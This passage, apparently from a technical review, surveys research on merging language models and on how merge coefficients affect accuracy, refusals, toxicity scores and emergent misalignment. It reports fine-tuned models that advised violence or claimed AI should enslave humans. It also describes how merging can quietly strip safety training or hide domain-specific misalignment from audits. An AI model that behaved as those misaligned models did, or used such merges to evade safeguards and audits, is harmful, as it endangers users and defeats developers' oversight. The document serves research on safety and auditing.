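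| Assistant's share (λ) | Accuracy on MMLU-Pro | Calibration error | Instructions followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 42.4% | 0.02 | 19.4% |
| 0.3 | 44.1% | 0.17 | 35.5% |
| 0.5 | 44.1% | 0.27 | 47.5% |
| 0.7 | 43.2% | 0.35 | 55.5% |
| 0.9 | 41.4% | 0.43 | 76.2% |
| 1 (assistant) | 39.8% | 0.53 | 77.1% |

The calibration error rises almost in proportion to λ, but accuracy peaks at 44.3% when λ is 0.4, above both parents. Hu and colleagues call merges like this "sweet spots" because they are more accurate and better calibrated than the assistant. Their headline gain of more than four points is over the assistant, while the gain over the base model, the more accurate parent, is 1.9 points.

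The sweet spot, λ = 0.4, is much less attractive to someone who wants an assistant, because the merged model follows only 40.7% of instructions there, about half as many as the assistant does. Hu and colleagues plot this trade-off separately. Their claim that merging improves on the assistant without a sacrifice holds only for accuracy and calibration on the same test.

The drop in instruction following also varies greatly between models. Mixing in a tenth of the base model lowered the score by 0.9 points in this Gemma model, by 14.6 in the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and by 33.8 in Llama 3.1 8B. The Llama merge followed only 39.2% of instructions, down from 73.0%, but Hu and colleagues present it as a success because it scored slightly higher than the assistant on a set of reasoning tasks and had a much lower calibration error.

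Some of the instruction-following scores are hard to explain. At λ = 0.4, the SLERP merge of the larger Qwen model followed 44.9% of instructions and the linear merge followed 27.0%, although their MMLU-Pro scores were nearly the same (45.1% and 45.2%). Either instruction following is very sensitive to small differences in the weights, or some of the tests went wrong.

Merging also changed how well a model could predict people's views. SimBench tests how well a model estimates the distribution of a group's answers across the options. The best merge scored 20.4, compared with 7.7 for the base model and 18.2 for the assistant. An overconfident model probably does badly because it puts nearly all its probability on one answer even when people disagree.

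Extrapolating beyond the post-trained model did not help. When Hu and colleagues set λ to 2 for Gemma, doubling the change from post-training, the model followed 10.3% of instructions and scored 11.6% on MMLU-Pro, which is close to chance.

### A tenth of the base model removes most of the safety gain

Hu and colleagues repeated the sweep with two safety tests. ToxiGen consists of machine-written statements about minority groups, some of them hateful, and a higher score is safer. WMDP measures hazardous knowledge, such as facts that could help someone build a biological weapon, so a lower score is safer.

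| Assistant's share (λ) | Gemma 12B, ToxiGen | Gemma 12B, WMDP | Qwen 7B, ToxiGen | Qwen 7B, WMDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 43.2 | 56.2 | 60.3 | 60.8 |
| 0.3 | 43.2 | 57.8 | 58.0 | 60.8 |
| 0.5 | 43.3 | 58.8 | 58.5 | 62.1 |
| 0.7 | 54.6 | 58.5 | 58.3 | 62.5 |
| 0.9 | 58.2 | 58.3 | 58.1 | 62.1 |
| 1 (assistant) | 86.4 | 56.4 | 82.8 | 58.4 |

The WMDP scores hardly change. On ToxiGen, the Gemma assistant scores 43.2 points higher than its base model, and 28.2 of those points are lost between λ = 1 and λ = 0.9. The Qwen model loses the entire difference in the same step. Hu and colleagues tested no values in between, so the fall could be steep but gradual, or sudden.

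For the Gemma model, that step improved accuracy and calibration and lowered the instruction-following score by less than a point. A developer looking only at those three measures would have had good reason to release the merge.

The meaning of the fall is less clear. Hu and colleagues describe ToxiGen as a test of generated toxicity, and say they ran all their evaluations with the LM Evaluation Harness program. In that program's standard ToxiGen task, the model judges whether a statement is hateful. If they used that task, the merged models became worse at recognising hateful statements, which does not necessarily mean they would write more of them. The score also stays at exactly 43.2 from λ = 0 to λ = 0.3, which would make sense if the model gave the same answer to every question.

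The developers of SmolLM3 also gave a weight of one tenth in their final merge to a checkpoint that had not been through preference training. That checkpoint had been trained more than a base model, so any effect could have been much smaller. But the Gemma and Qwen results show that a tenth is a large enough share to be worth testing.

### Whether a merge is at least as safe as its base model

Hu and colleagues write that any merge of a base model and its assistant is "inherently at least as safe as the base model alone". They also say that no merged model in their results was less safe than its base.

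The paper's own scores do not establish a minimum level of safety for the merges. All nine Qwen merges scored 1.0 to 2.5 points below the base model on ToxiGen. On WMDP, all nine Gemma merges and six of the nine Qwen merges showed more hazardous knowledge than their base models. These differences are small and may be noise, so the merges may be about as safe as the base models on these two tests.

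The use of "inherently" depends on a different argument, that merging adds no new risk because the base model is already public. This is somewhat persuasive, since anyone who can download both models can merge them in minutes, and Song and Zheng point out that subtracting the task vector of safety training can recover an unaligned model. Someone determined to remove an open model's safeguards therefore doesn't need a developer to publish a merge.

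But the argument concerns only what is already available to people who want to misuse a model. It leaves out how the merged model behaves and how much more useful an assistant can be than a base model. At λ = 0.8, the Gemma merge solved 52.9% of difficult mathematics problems and followed 67.1% of instructions, compared with 16.3% and 19.4% for the base model. Its ToxiGen score was 58.1, far below the assistant's 86.4. A model with most of an assistant's abilities and much weaker safeguards could be more dangerous than a base model that is hard to direct.

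If a company replaces its assistant with a merge, its users will notice how the merge differs from the old assistant, so for them the base model is also the wrong comparison. Hu and colleagues do warn developers to test any merge thoroughly for safety before using it.

### Coefficients as a dial between preferences

In 2023, two groups proposed using merge coefficients to choose between conflicting preferences. Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023) describe one method in *Rewarded soups*, and Rame later led the work on WARP.

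Developers usually balance two rewards, R₁ and R₂, by training a model on a weighted sum, (1 − μ)R₁ + μR₂. Each new balance requires another training run. Rewarded soups needs only one run for each reward, both from the same starting model. The developer then merges the two trained models in proportions 1 − λ and λ, and can choose λ after training.

Rame and colleagues trained LLaMA-7B to summarise news, with one reward for completeness and another for factual accuracy. The merged models offered nearly the same choice of trade-offs as models trained separately for each balance. On a measure of how far each set of models fell short of an ideal point (lower is better), the merged models scored 0.367 and the separately trained models 0.340. For summaries of Reddit posts, the merged models did slightly better, scoring 1.176 against 1.186.

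They also used the method to adjust how cautiously a simulated humanoid walked. They rewarded one model for speed alone and the other for speed minus a penalty for large movements. Mixtures of the two walked with intermediate caution, although a model trained directly with half the penalty did slightly better.

The method depends on a condition that applies to each reward separately:

reward of the mixture ≥ (1 − λ) × reward of model 1 + λ × reward of model 2

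When reward is plotted against λ, the curve must never fall below the straight line between the two parents' rewards. Rame and colleagues expect this condition to hold when both models start from the same pretrained weights and stay close together during training. In their language-model experiments, they froze the original model and trained only adapters, which are small sets of added weights. They found that the condition held across their tasks, and proved that it holds approximately for a simplified kind of reward.

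A simple case shows why the curve can lie above the line. Suppose each reward falls with the square of the distance from the weights that maximise it, and each parent is at the maximum for its own reward. An equal mixture is half as far from each maximum as the other parent is, so it loses only a quarter as much of that reward. The mixture therefore keeps 75% of each parent's advantage over the other, although each parent's share of the mixture is only 50%.

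However, the condition does not guarantee that behavior changes gradually with λ. It rules out a reward below the line but allows a sudden rise above it. A model whose refusals jumped from rare to frequent at λ = 0.05 could satisfy the condition if the reward was for refusing.

Jang, Kim and colleagues (2023) applied the idea to the style of answers in *Personalized Soups*. They trained six models from Tulu-7B, an early open assistant, for three pairs of opposing preferences:

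- answers a primary-school pupil could understand, or answers only a specialist could follow
- concise answers, or answers with full background
- friendly and humorous answers, or unfriendly ones

A user picks one preference from each of three pairs, and the program averages the three corresponding models. Six models cover all eight combinations. Ten pairs would need 20 models, instead of one for each of the 1,024 combinations.

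Jang and colleagues compared the soups with a single model they trained on all eight combinations, with the user's preferences stated in the prompt. GPT-4 favoured the soups in 53.0% of comparisons, leaving out ties, but human judges favoured them in only 43.8%. Human judges favoured the soups over the original Tulu model 60.6% of the time, so the soups did express the chosen preferences to some degree. GPT-4 and the human judges disagreed on whether they did so better than the model trained in the ordinary way, and the test had only 50 prompts.

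In the more recent *Personality Vector*, Sun, Baek and Kim make task vectors from models fine-tuned on particular personality traits and merge them into another model to adjust those traits. But merging can do other damage even when the score for the desired preference rises. *The Pitfalls of Text Degeneration When Aligning LLMs Through Model Merge* reports, from tests of sixteen models with 7 to 70 billion weights, that steering models by merging can make their text degenerate even when overall performance seems to improve.

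Rame and colleagues argue that an adjustable merge coefficient makes decisions about values more transparent. If engineers fix the balance before training, users have to accept it, whereas a coefficient is a visible number that people can discuss and change. This argument depends on someone publishing the coefficient, which Cohere, for example, did not do for Command A. Rame and colleagues also acknowledge that models tailored to each user could reinforce people's biases.

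### Merging models or mixing their data

A developer who wants a model to be helpful, honest and harmless can combine the training data for all three aims, or train separate models and merge them. Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025) compare these approaches in *Mix Data or Merge Models?*. They started from two assistants, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, and used DPO to train five versions of each on different preference data. Three versions were trained for a single aim, one for helpfulness and honesty, and one for helpfulness and harmlessness. They then merged each assistant's five versions using 12 existing methods and one of their own, and compared the results with those from three ways of mixing the data.

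The honesty score is the share of answers that GPT-4 judged free of invented facts. Harmlessness is the average of two scores, one for responding safely to harmful requests and one for answering harmless requests that look dangerous. The overall gain is the average percentage improvement in helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. These are the main results for Llama:

| Model | Honesty | Safe responses | Harmless requests answered | Overall gain |
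|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting assistant | 53.5 | 91.2 | 27.0 | – |
| Five parents (range) | 53.3 to 56.0 | 89.8 to 92.4 | 22.0 to 58.9 | −0.3% to 9.7% |
| Best data mixture | 55.6 | 92.1 | 50.1 | 10.2% |
| Weight average | 57.8 | 91.7 | 41.5 | 7.4% |
| Rewarded soup | 57.6 | 90.9 | 50.1 | 9.6% |
| TIES | 54.3 | 89.1 | 29.1 | 0.5% |
| DELLA with TIES | 54.0 | 88.0 | 70.0 | 11.1% |
| TSVM | 56.2 | 89.4 | 67.8 | 13.0% |
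| RESM | 58.2 | 89.9 | 69.3 | 15.0% |

DELLA, like DARE, drops some of each parent's weight changes before merging. TSVM splits the changes in each layer into separate directions, keeps the strongest, and reduces the overlap between parents. RESM, the new method, also adapts the number of directions to each layer and adjusts each parent's influence based on its unusually large changes.

The best merges beat the best data mixture. For Llama, their advantage may be slightly larger than reported, because the mixture's two harmlessness scores average 71.1, not the 73.2 that Yang and colleagues used. With the corrected figure, the mixture's overall gain is about 9.0%. The gains for Mistral were much smaller: 1.5% for the best data mixture, and 2.5% and 3.4% for the merging methods TSVM and RESM. All three Mistral models scored lower on honesty than the original assistant.

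The size of RESM's gain for Llama depends heavily on how Yang and colleagues count refusals. About three quarters of the gain comes from harmlessness, and that improvement comes entirely from answering more harmless requests. RESM's safe responses to harmful requests fell by 1.2 points. Without the test of needless refusals, the gain is 2.9% for RESM and 3.3% for the plain weight average, which reverses their order. Reducing needless refusals is worthwhile, but anyone choosing between these merges is judging how to weigh it against safety.

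Several merges also scored outside the range of their parents, which testing the parents would not have predicted. TSVM, RESM and DELLA with TIES all answered more harmless requests than any parent did. DELLA with TIES also responded safely to harmful requests less often than any parent did.

Most of these comparisons change the merging method, so they do not isolate the coefficient. The comparison between the weight average and the rewarded soup comes closest, since both are linear averages of the same five models and presumably differ only in how much weight each model gets. The soup answered 50.1% of the harmless requests and the weight average 41.5%. For Mistral, the corresponding scores were almost the same, at 72.5% and 72.9%.

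Merging also has good alternatives. When Yang and colleagues trained the Llama assistant on two kinds of preference data in turn, without merging, it gained 13.0% overall, the same as TSVM in the main experiment. In an earlier multilingual study with a similar title, *Mix Data or Merge Models?*, Aakanksha (2024) found that merging generally balanced safety and performance better than mixing data, but that some merging methods brought no consistent improvement.

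### Equal coefficients can give unequal influence

Merging two models with a coefficient of 0.5 can give them unequal influence, as Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026) show in *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*. They fine-tuned two versions of a 1-billion-parameter Gemma assistant. One learned to rate the harmfulness of medical requests on a four-level scale, and the other learned to refuse harmful requests disguised to get past a model's safeguards.

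The rating model chose the correct level 77.0% of the time but refused 0.8% of the disguised requests. The refusing model refused 88.0% of those requests and almost never gave a correct rating. An equal linear merge of the two refused 81.1% and rated 12.7% correctly. Merges made with TIES, or with DARE and TIES combined, refused even more of the requests, and their ratings were correct less than 1% of the time.

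The two task vectors were almost at right angles, so the parents' changes to the weights did not oppose each other. But the refusing model's task vector was four to five times as long in every layer, and multiplying both vectors by 0.5 preserves that ratio. Making their lengths equal would require coefficients of roughly 0.82 for the rating model and 0.18 for the refusing model. Choudhary and colleagues suggest adjusting the coefficients for length but did not test it.

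Length is probably only part of the explanation. The refusing model had about 29 times as much training data as the rating model, so Choudhary and colleagues retrained it on the same number of examples. This greatly reduced its large weight changes, but an equal linear merge still rated only 10.5% of requests correctly. DARE with TIES rated the most requests correctly, at 20.0%, and its refusals fell to 29.2%.

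With four levels, random guessing would be right about 25% of the time. A merged model that scores well below that is probably failing to give a rating in many cases, perhaps because it refuses to. The test cannot show whether the model has lost the ability to recognise harm or no longer reports what it recognises. Either way, it has lost the rating behaviour, which someone who knew only that the shares were equal would not have expected.

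A published merge coefficient is hard for an outsider to interpret without the parent models' weights. If Cohere disclosed that its safety specialist had a share of 0.2, the specialist's influence would still depend on how far safety training had moved its weights from the common starting point.

### When one parent is unsafe

Hammoud (2024), in *Model Merging and Safety Alignment*, tested several popular merging methods and found that they passed on a parent model's misalignment along with its expertise. Anyone who merges a safe general assistant with a specialist model downloaded from the internet takes this risk, because fine-tuning for a specialist subject can unintentionally weaken a model's safeguards.

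In the proposed remedy, the developer first generates synthetic examples of safe behaviour and of the specialist subject. Both sets are then used in a merging method that tunes the merge on example data, so that the merge preserves safety as it would any other skill. Hammoud reports that the resulting models did well in both expertise and alignment.

This should help with the kinds of harmful request that the synthetic examples cover. But it does not control dispositions outside those examples, such as admitting doubt. The search that Maiti and colleagues used to make their soups has the same limitation.

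Thakkar, Fournier and colleagues found in *Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors Provides Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-offs in LLMs* that interpolating between the task vectors from specialist training and from alignment made specialist models safer while preserving their usefulness, so this simpler approach may sometimes be enough.

### Why some scores follow the coefficient and others jump

Hu and colleagues' results can be checked against the condition from *Rewarded soups*. For the larger Gemma model at λ = 0.5, a straight line between the parents predicts a calibration error of 0.28 and instruction following of 48.2%. The measured values were 0.27 and 47.5%. On ToxiGen, the line predicts 82.1 at λ = 0.9, but the merged model scored 58.2.

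One likely reason is that Google's base model and assistant are further apart than the models Rame and colleagues mixed, which had each been trained briefly from the same assistant. Google's two models are separated by the whole of post-training, so there is more room for behaviour to change unexpectedly between them.

The type of measurement probably matters too. Calibration error changes gradually with the model's probabilities. A yes-or-no test counts only the more probable answer, so its result can switch as abruptly as the borderline refusal in the earlier two-parent example, and on many similar questions at once. Real refusals may also switch abruptly, because a model that begins an answer with an apology usually goes on to refuse.

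None of these studies measured that directly. Hu and colleagues varied the coefficient finely but did not test refusals, Yang and colleagues tested refusals but mainly varied the method, and Choudhary and colleagues tested refusals only at equal shares. None of the three tested flattery. The experiment would take few resources, since the parent models are public. Running Yang and colleagues' 1,319 harmless requests at twenty values of λ, most of them between 0.9 and 1, would require 26,380 answers.

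## Experiments on behaviours that nobody trained for

The experiments so far mostly measured behaviours that at least one parent had been trained to show, such as refusing requests. But training also changes how a model behaves in situations its examples never cover, and many of an assistant's dispositions probably arise this way. *On Emergent Capabilities and Model Merging* (Zhou and Rodolà, 2026) tested how merging affects two untrained behaviours, one harmful and one useful. How much survived depended heavily on what the other parent had learned.

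### Emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment is broad harmful behaviour that appears after training on narrow harmful data. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) describe the original example in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which every answer contained an undisclosed security flaw. The model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, sometimes advising violence or asserting that AI should enslave humans. On selected questions, 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none of the original model's.

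Training on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user in the examples had asked for it, such as for teaching. Betley and colleagues therefore suspect that the model learns from the intention the examples imply, as well as from the code. Other researchers have produced emergent misalignment by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless advice about extreme sports.

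Tests of refusal can miss emergent misalignment almost entirely. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) repeated the GPT-4o experiment and found that the model trained on insecure code refused 98.1% of harmful requests, while a model trained on secure code refused 99.0%. But on a test of deception, where a higher score is better, the insecure-code model scored 26.9% and the secure-code model scored 50.0%.

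### Measuring what a merge keeps

Zhou and Rodolà used four published adapters, two for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B and two for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. In each pair, one adapter had made the model misaligned through bad medical advice and the other through risky financial advice. Each of the four resulting models gave harmful advice in its own field, which was the trained behaviour, and harmful answers to general questions, which was the emergent one.

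Two matching sets of eight questions tested for the two behaviours. For example, one general question asks how to make a quick buck, and in the financial version a financial advisor asks the same thing. A language model judged the answers, and the score was the share of coherent answers it rated misaligned.

To merge a misaligned adapter with a partner, they mixed the changes that each makes to the frozen model's weights:

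ΔW(λ) = (1 − λ) × ΔW(misaligned) + λ × ΔW(partner)

Here λ is the partner's share. In most experiments they first rescaled the partner's changes in each part of the network to the same size as the misaligned adapter's. This avoids the problem Choudhary and colleagues found, where one parent dominated an equal merge because its task vector was much longer.

They then calculated how much of each behaviour remained:

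retention = (score after merging − floor) / (original score − floor)

The floor is what the model would score without any adapter, which is zero for both kinds of misalignment. If the share of misaligned answers falls from 30% to 12%, for example, retention is 40%.

### Two misaligned parents

When Zhou and Rodolà merged the medical and financial adapters, most of the broad misalignment survived. With a benign partner, it soon disappeared:

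| Partner's share (λ) | Qwen, misaligned partner | Qwen, benign partner | Llama, misaligned partner | Llama, benign partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 89% | 78% | 92% | 77% |
| 0.2 | 91% | 62% | 86% | 45% |
| 0.3 | 83% | 37% | 88% | 19% |
| 0.4 | 96% | 10% | 83% | 5% |
| 0.5 | 95% | 1% | 92% | 1% |
| 0.6 | 96% | 0% | 91% | 0% |

For the misaligned partners, the percentages are relative to the weighted mean of the two parents' scores. If a benign partner weakened misalignment in proportion to its share, 60% would remain at λ = 0.4. The actual figures were 10% and 5%, so misalignment is another behaviour that does not vary linearly with the coefficient.

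The two adapters had learned different harmful advice, so the merge must have preserved something they had in common. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) looked for it in three misaligned versions of a smaller Qwen model, trained on medical, financial and sports advice. They ranked each model's attention heads, the components that move information between words, by their link to misalignment. Three heads were in the top five for all three models. Replacing the output of each model's top five heads with the original model's cut misaligned answers from 38.9% to 22.9% in the medical model, from 50.7% to 12.5% in the financial one and from 41.7% to 11.1% in the sports one.

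*Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) gives similar evidence about individual weights. In its experiments, removing weights involved in misalignment from harmful advice in one field, before training a model on harmful advice in another, often reduced the broad misalignment that followed. If different kinds of harmful advice change many of the same weights, averaging would largely preserve those changes.

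### Older evidence on biases and memorised text

Zaman, Choshen and Srivastava saw a similar pattern in much smaller models three years earlier (*Fuse to Forget*, 2023). They trained copies of BERT, an early text model, to classify film reviews, and planted a different shortcut in each copy's data, such as a special word that gave away the answer. An average of six copies lost nearly all the shortcuts and classified ordinary reviews slightly better than the original copies did. When two copies shared one shortcut and each had another of its own, the merged model mostly kept the shared shortcut and lost the others.

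They found the same with memorised text, which survived averaging better when all the parent models had seen it. They trained three copies of GPT-2 on 3,000 news articles each, 1,000 of which were common to all three. A score of 1 means no memorisation, and lower scores mean more. Each copy scored 0.22 on its own articles. The averaged model scored 0.24 on the shared articles and about 0.66 on articles that only one parent had seen.

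Zaman and colleagues also trained one classifier with a bias related to the age of a tweet's author and another with a gender bias. They merged the two classifiers twice, choosing a separate coefficient for each bias. One merge reduced the gap between the predictions for younger and older authors from 0.185 to 0.063, and the other reduced the gap between men and women from 0.122 to 0.047. Accuracy fell by less than a percentage point. A single model trained on all the data had a larger age gap (0.099) than the merged model, but a smaller gender gap (0.033).

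This suggests that soups remove the quirks of one run better than they remove faults shared by all the runs. For example, parents trained on the same preference data may all have learned to flatter, and averaging them would probably preserve the flattery.

But two parents can behave alike for different reasons. In one of the BERT experiments, both parents passed the test for a shortcut, although they had learned different rules. As the coefficient changed, one rule replaced the other, and the two almost never worked together. Zaman and colleagues warn that a test which either rule can pass may hide this change. In the product example at the start, merging two parents with the same behaviour removed it completely. Finding the same behaviour in both parents is good evidence, but not proof, that a merge will keep it.

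### One misaligned parent

Merging with a benign partner weakened both kinds of misalignment, but the broad kind usually faded faster. When the partner had a 0.4 share, Qwen's medical model kept 10% of its broad misalignment and 37% of its harmful medical behaviour. Zhou and Rodolà compared the two kinds in 28 settings, using seven shares for each of the four models. The harmful behaviour that the models were trained on survived significantly better in 22 settings, and broad misalignment survived significantly better in none. In most of the other six, merging had barely any effect or both behaviours were almost gone.

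The result does not seem to depend on one partner or on how strict the judge was. With two other partners, trained for mathematics and information retrieval, the gap on the Llama models was again significant in 22 of 28 settings and never reversed. Changing the judge's cut-offs left 19 to 22 of the original 28 settings significant. A person who rated 62 of the answers agreed with the judge on 90% of them. But all 56 settings come from the same four misaligned adapters in two fields, so they are far from independent.

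Zhou and Rodolà attribute the gap to redundancy. When they kept random parts of each adapter's changes, without merging in a partner, the trained behaviour survived better than the broad misalignment in all 30 comparisons. With 60% of the changes left, Qwen kept roughly 30% of its trained harm and Llama roughly 20%, while neither kept more than about 10% of its broad misalignment. *Convergent linear representations of emergent misalignment* gives some independent support for the idea that the two behaviours are partly separate. It describes a model with nine very small adapters, some of which produced the narrow harm while the rest produced the general misalignment.

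Another, simpler explanation may be that training affects a model most strongly on questions like its examples. Its harmful answers to those questions could then persist through more dilution, just as strongly learned refusals persisted at a smaller η in the WARP example.

*Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* finds the general solution more stable and efficient than the narrow one. This finding and Zhou and Rodolà's could both be right despite their apparent conflict, because the former compares different ways a model could learn the harmful data, whereas Zhou and Rodolà compare two behaviours of the same model.

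### Some merging methods remove more than others

Zhou and Rodolà also compared five merging methods with a benign partner. These are the results when the partner had a 0.2 share:

| Method | Qwen, broad | Qwen, trained | Llama, broad | Llama, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 55% | 70% | 44% | 69% |
| DARE | 56% | 76% | 43% | 69% |
| Magnitude pruning | 40% | 70% | 37% | 61% |
| DARE with TIES | 39% | 59% | 33% | 49% |
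| TIES | 26% | 50% | 14% | 36% |

Magnitude pruning here means dropping the smaller changes before merging. Linear merging and DARE generally preserved the most of both behaviours, and the two methods that use TIES preserved the least. Small gaps between methods mean little, because the order varied slightly at other shares and the linear figures differ somewhat from those in the main experiment.

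On Qwen, linear merging at a 0.3 share and TIES at a 0.2 share both left 50% of the harmful medical behaviour, but TIES left less of the broad misalignment (26%, compared with 34% for linear merging). The choice of method can therefore change how a merged model scores on a general safety test without changing how harmful it is on medical questions.

### A skill that merging could not assemble

The useful behaviour comes from activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025, *Activation Oracles*). An oracle's prompt contains some of these numbers and a question, such as whether the original text was positive.

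In one test, an oracle must identify a secret word from the activations of a model trained to hint at the word without ever saying it. The oracle was not trained on this task or on activations from any fine-tuned model. Karvonen and colleagues' oracle identified the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method of interpreting a model's internals.

Zhou and Rodolà merged two oracles, each trained on one task, and compared the merges with a joint oracle trained on both. One of the two classified text from activations, and the other answered questions about a model's system prompt (its standing instructions). On secret words, neither parent scored above 9.5%, the merges scored between 6.2% and 12.6%, and the joint oracle scored 23.7%. The best merge reached 84% of the joint oracle's performance on classification but only 53% of its score on secret words.

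To see why, they looked for the mixture of the parents' changes that came closest to the joint oracle's:

ΔW(joint) ≈ α × ΔW(classification) + β × ΔW(questions)

The best values of α and β accounted for 37% of the joint oracle's change, measured by squared length, in Qwen3-8B and 30% in Gemma 2 9B. Choosing separate values for every part of the network raised these figures only to 40% and 33%. The part of the change that no mixture could reproduce scored 0% on secret words on its own. When Zhou and Rodolà gradually added it to the best mixture for Qwen, the score rose almost linearly from 9.7% to 23.7%.

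This is good evidence that a weighted merge cannot reproduce the joint oracle's weights, but weaker evidence for their broader claim that merging cannot create such a skill, because other weights might also produce it. The best merge did slightly better than either parent. In other work, *A Pipeline to Assess Merging Methods via Behavior and Internals* (2025) found that merged models usually perform between their parents, but can encode some knowledge of grammar more strongly than any parent. Maiti and colleagues' soup also completed tasks that all its parents had failed.

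Scores for activation oracles also need some caution. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) explains that an oracle may reconstruct the surrounding text from the activations and answer from that text. Zhou and Rodolà reduced this problem by leaving out prompts for which the base model already revealed the word.

The joint oracle and the merges learned from the same two tasks, so someone who looked only at the training data would miss this difference too.

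### Adapters, full weights and the size of the partner

Zhou and Rodolà merged only adapters, while Meta, Ai2 and Cohere averaged full sets of weights. Zhou and Rodolà's results may not carry over to full weights, because training an adapter can affect a model differently from training all its weights. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, trained Qwen2.5-32B both ways on the same insecure code. The adapter version gave misaligned answers 3.4% of the time and the fully trained version 0.3%. However, full training on bad medical advice also produced broad misalignment, in about 24% of answers.

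Rescaling the partners also differs from ordinary practice, so Zhou and Rodolà ran some merges without it. With a mathematics adapter, the trained harm again survived better at all five shares they tested. But a retrieval adapter that strongly aligned the model removed both kinds of misalignment at a share of only 10%. A strongly aligned partner can therefore have a much larger effect than its share suggests, and the order in which behaviours fade doesn't matter if both disappear at once.

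The measurement may be fragile. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, alternately trained Qwen2.5-14B on risky and safe financial advice. Just 40 safe examples seemed to realign the model, and later risky training did not make it misaligned again. They noticed that the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When they matched the lengths, risky training could make the realigned model misaligned again. A merge may also change the length of a model's answers, so comparisons between a merge and its parents should check for differences in length.

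### When misalignment appears during training

If misalignment appears partway through a training run, the choice of checkpoints to average could determine whether it reaches the final model. Schreiber and Goldstein trained adapters for 12 open models on insecure code and tested checkpoints along the way. Only two models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, became misaligned with both random seeds, while three others did so with one. One of these three, Llama 3.1 70B, showed a significant effect with one seed and narrowly missed significance with the other. The models averaged into a model soup could therefore differ in how misaligned they are, even if only their seeds differ.

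In the seven runs that became misaligned, the models had learned an average of 93% of the coding task before the misalignment was detectable. In one DeepSeek run, the model had learned 93.3% of the task by step 8 of 40, and its alignment deteriorated sharply afterwards.

By contrast, all 12 models trained on bad medical advice became misaligned, on average after learning 38.6% of the task. Early stopping could not prevent this in any of them while keeping 90% of what the model had learned. This may be partly because the alignment test includes questions about harm and safety, which overlap with medical advice.

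Schreiber and Goldstein did not average any checkpoints. If Zhou and Rodolà's results apply within a single run, an average of several late checkpoints would keep most of the misalignment, because those checkpoints are all misaligned. Adding enough early checkpoints to the average could remove it.

Other researchers are less convinced that misalignment comes late. Betley and colleagues followed a 32-billion-parameter Qwen coding model and found that it kept improving at the task after the misalignment became visible. They doubt that stopping training early would be a simple remedy. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that misalignment mostly increased steadily as the model learned the harmful data better. Changing the learning-rate schedule did not much reduce misalignment in models that had learned the data equally well.

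Schreiber and Goldstein's definition of a safe checkpoint may explain some of the disagreement. They call a checkpoint safe if its alignment score does not differ significantly from that of a model trained on secure code. Checkpoints could therefore count as safe for some time while a small difference grew.

### Why auditing the parents is not enough

Auditing each parent model is useful, but it does not establish how the merged model will behave. Zhou and Rodolà conclude that an audit of one parent describes the merged model only if the rest of the mixture shares the behaviour in question. This matters for good behaviour as well as bad. Suppose a model fine-tuned for safety on a few thousand examples has learned to be careful in many situations the examples do not cover. If that general caution fades as emergent misalignment did, merging the model with five others could remove it while leaving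 the refusals the model was trained to give. Nobody has tested this directly.

Merged models can also fall outside their parents' range, as several of Yang and colleagues' merges did on refusals. Examining the parents' internal workings isn't enough to predict a merged model's behaviour either. Choudhary and colleagues identified the attention heads that their harm-rating model needed. After merging, 49% to 65% of those heads were still necessary, but the merged model's ratings were almost always wrong. Some merged models also depended on heads that neither parent had needed.

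The merged model therefore needs its own audit. But developers commonly test a merge on the tasks its parents were trained for, as Song and Zheng describe, and this can miss behaviour that nobody intended. A broad safety audit can miss misbehaviour concentrated in one domain. Suppose a medical model gives misaligned answers to 20% of general questions and 60% of medical ones. If it had a 0.4 share of a merge, those rates would fall to 2% and about 22%, given the retention that Zhou and Rodolà measured at that share. An auditor who asked the merged model 50 general questions would have a 36% chance of seeing no misaligned answers.

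Before the merge, the misaligned answers to general questions would have alerted an auditor to the problem. To find it after the merge, the auditor would have to ask about medicine, and might not know that one parent model was trained on medical advice. The danger is greatest when the benign model has a moderate share of the merge. At an equal share, both behaviours had almost disappeared in the comparison of merging methods.

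*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) proposes a benchmark that measures eight misaligned behaviours separately, before and after fine-tuning. It distinguishes harm within the subject area of the fine-tuning data from harm elsewhere, and compares each harmful dataset with a matched harmless one. The same design would work for a merged model if the auditor also tested its parent models.

Activation oracles might help when the auditor does not know which field to ask about. Karvonen and colleagues gave their oracle the difference between a fine-tuned model's activations and the original model's. The oracle could often identify the field of the harmful training, such as risky finance, even though most of the models they tested behaved normally on unrelated questions. They did not try this on merged models, where the difference would also include the partner's changes.

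## Rio 3.5: an undisclosed merge identified from its weights

Outsiders can sometimes detect an undisclosed merge. In June 2026, Nex-AGI, an AI laboratory at the Shanghai Innovation Institute, compared a new model from Rio de Janeiro's city government with two public models and concluded that the new model was a weighted average of the two. The city's IT company, IplanRIO, then acknowledged the merge.

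### What IplanRIO released

The city had announced Rio 3 Open, a family of six models, in April. AkitaOnRails' *The Rio 3.5 LLM Controversy. Plagiarism?* (2026), a programmer's account of the dispute, reports that IplanRIO's president described them as modified versions of Alibaba's Qwen. Planned uses included serving residents, analysing accountability documents and looking for suspicious activity in security footage.

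Rio-3.5-Open-397B followed in June. It has 397 billion weights and uses about 17 billion of them for each token. The original model card survives in Manusagents' *Rio-3.5-Open-397B*, a copy of the release under another account. In the card, IplanRIO described the model as "Post-trained from Qwen 3.5 397B" and thanked the Qwen team, but did not mention Nex-AGI.

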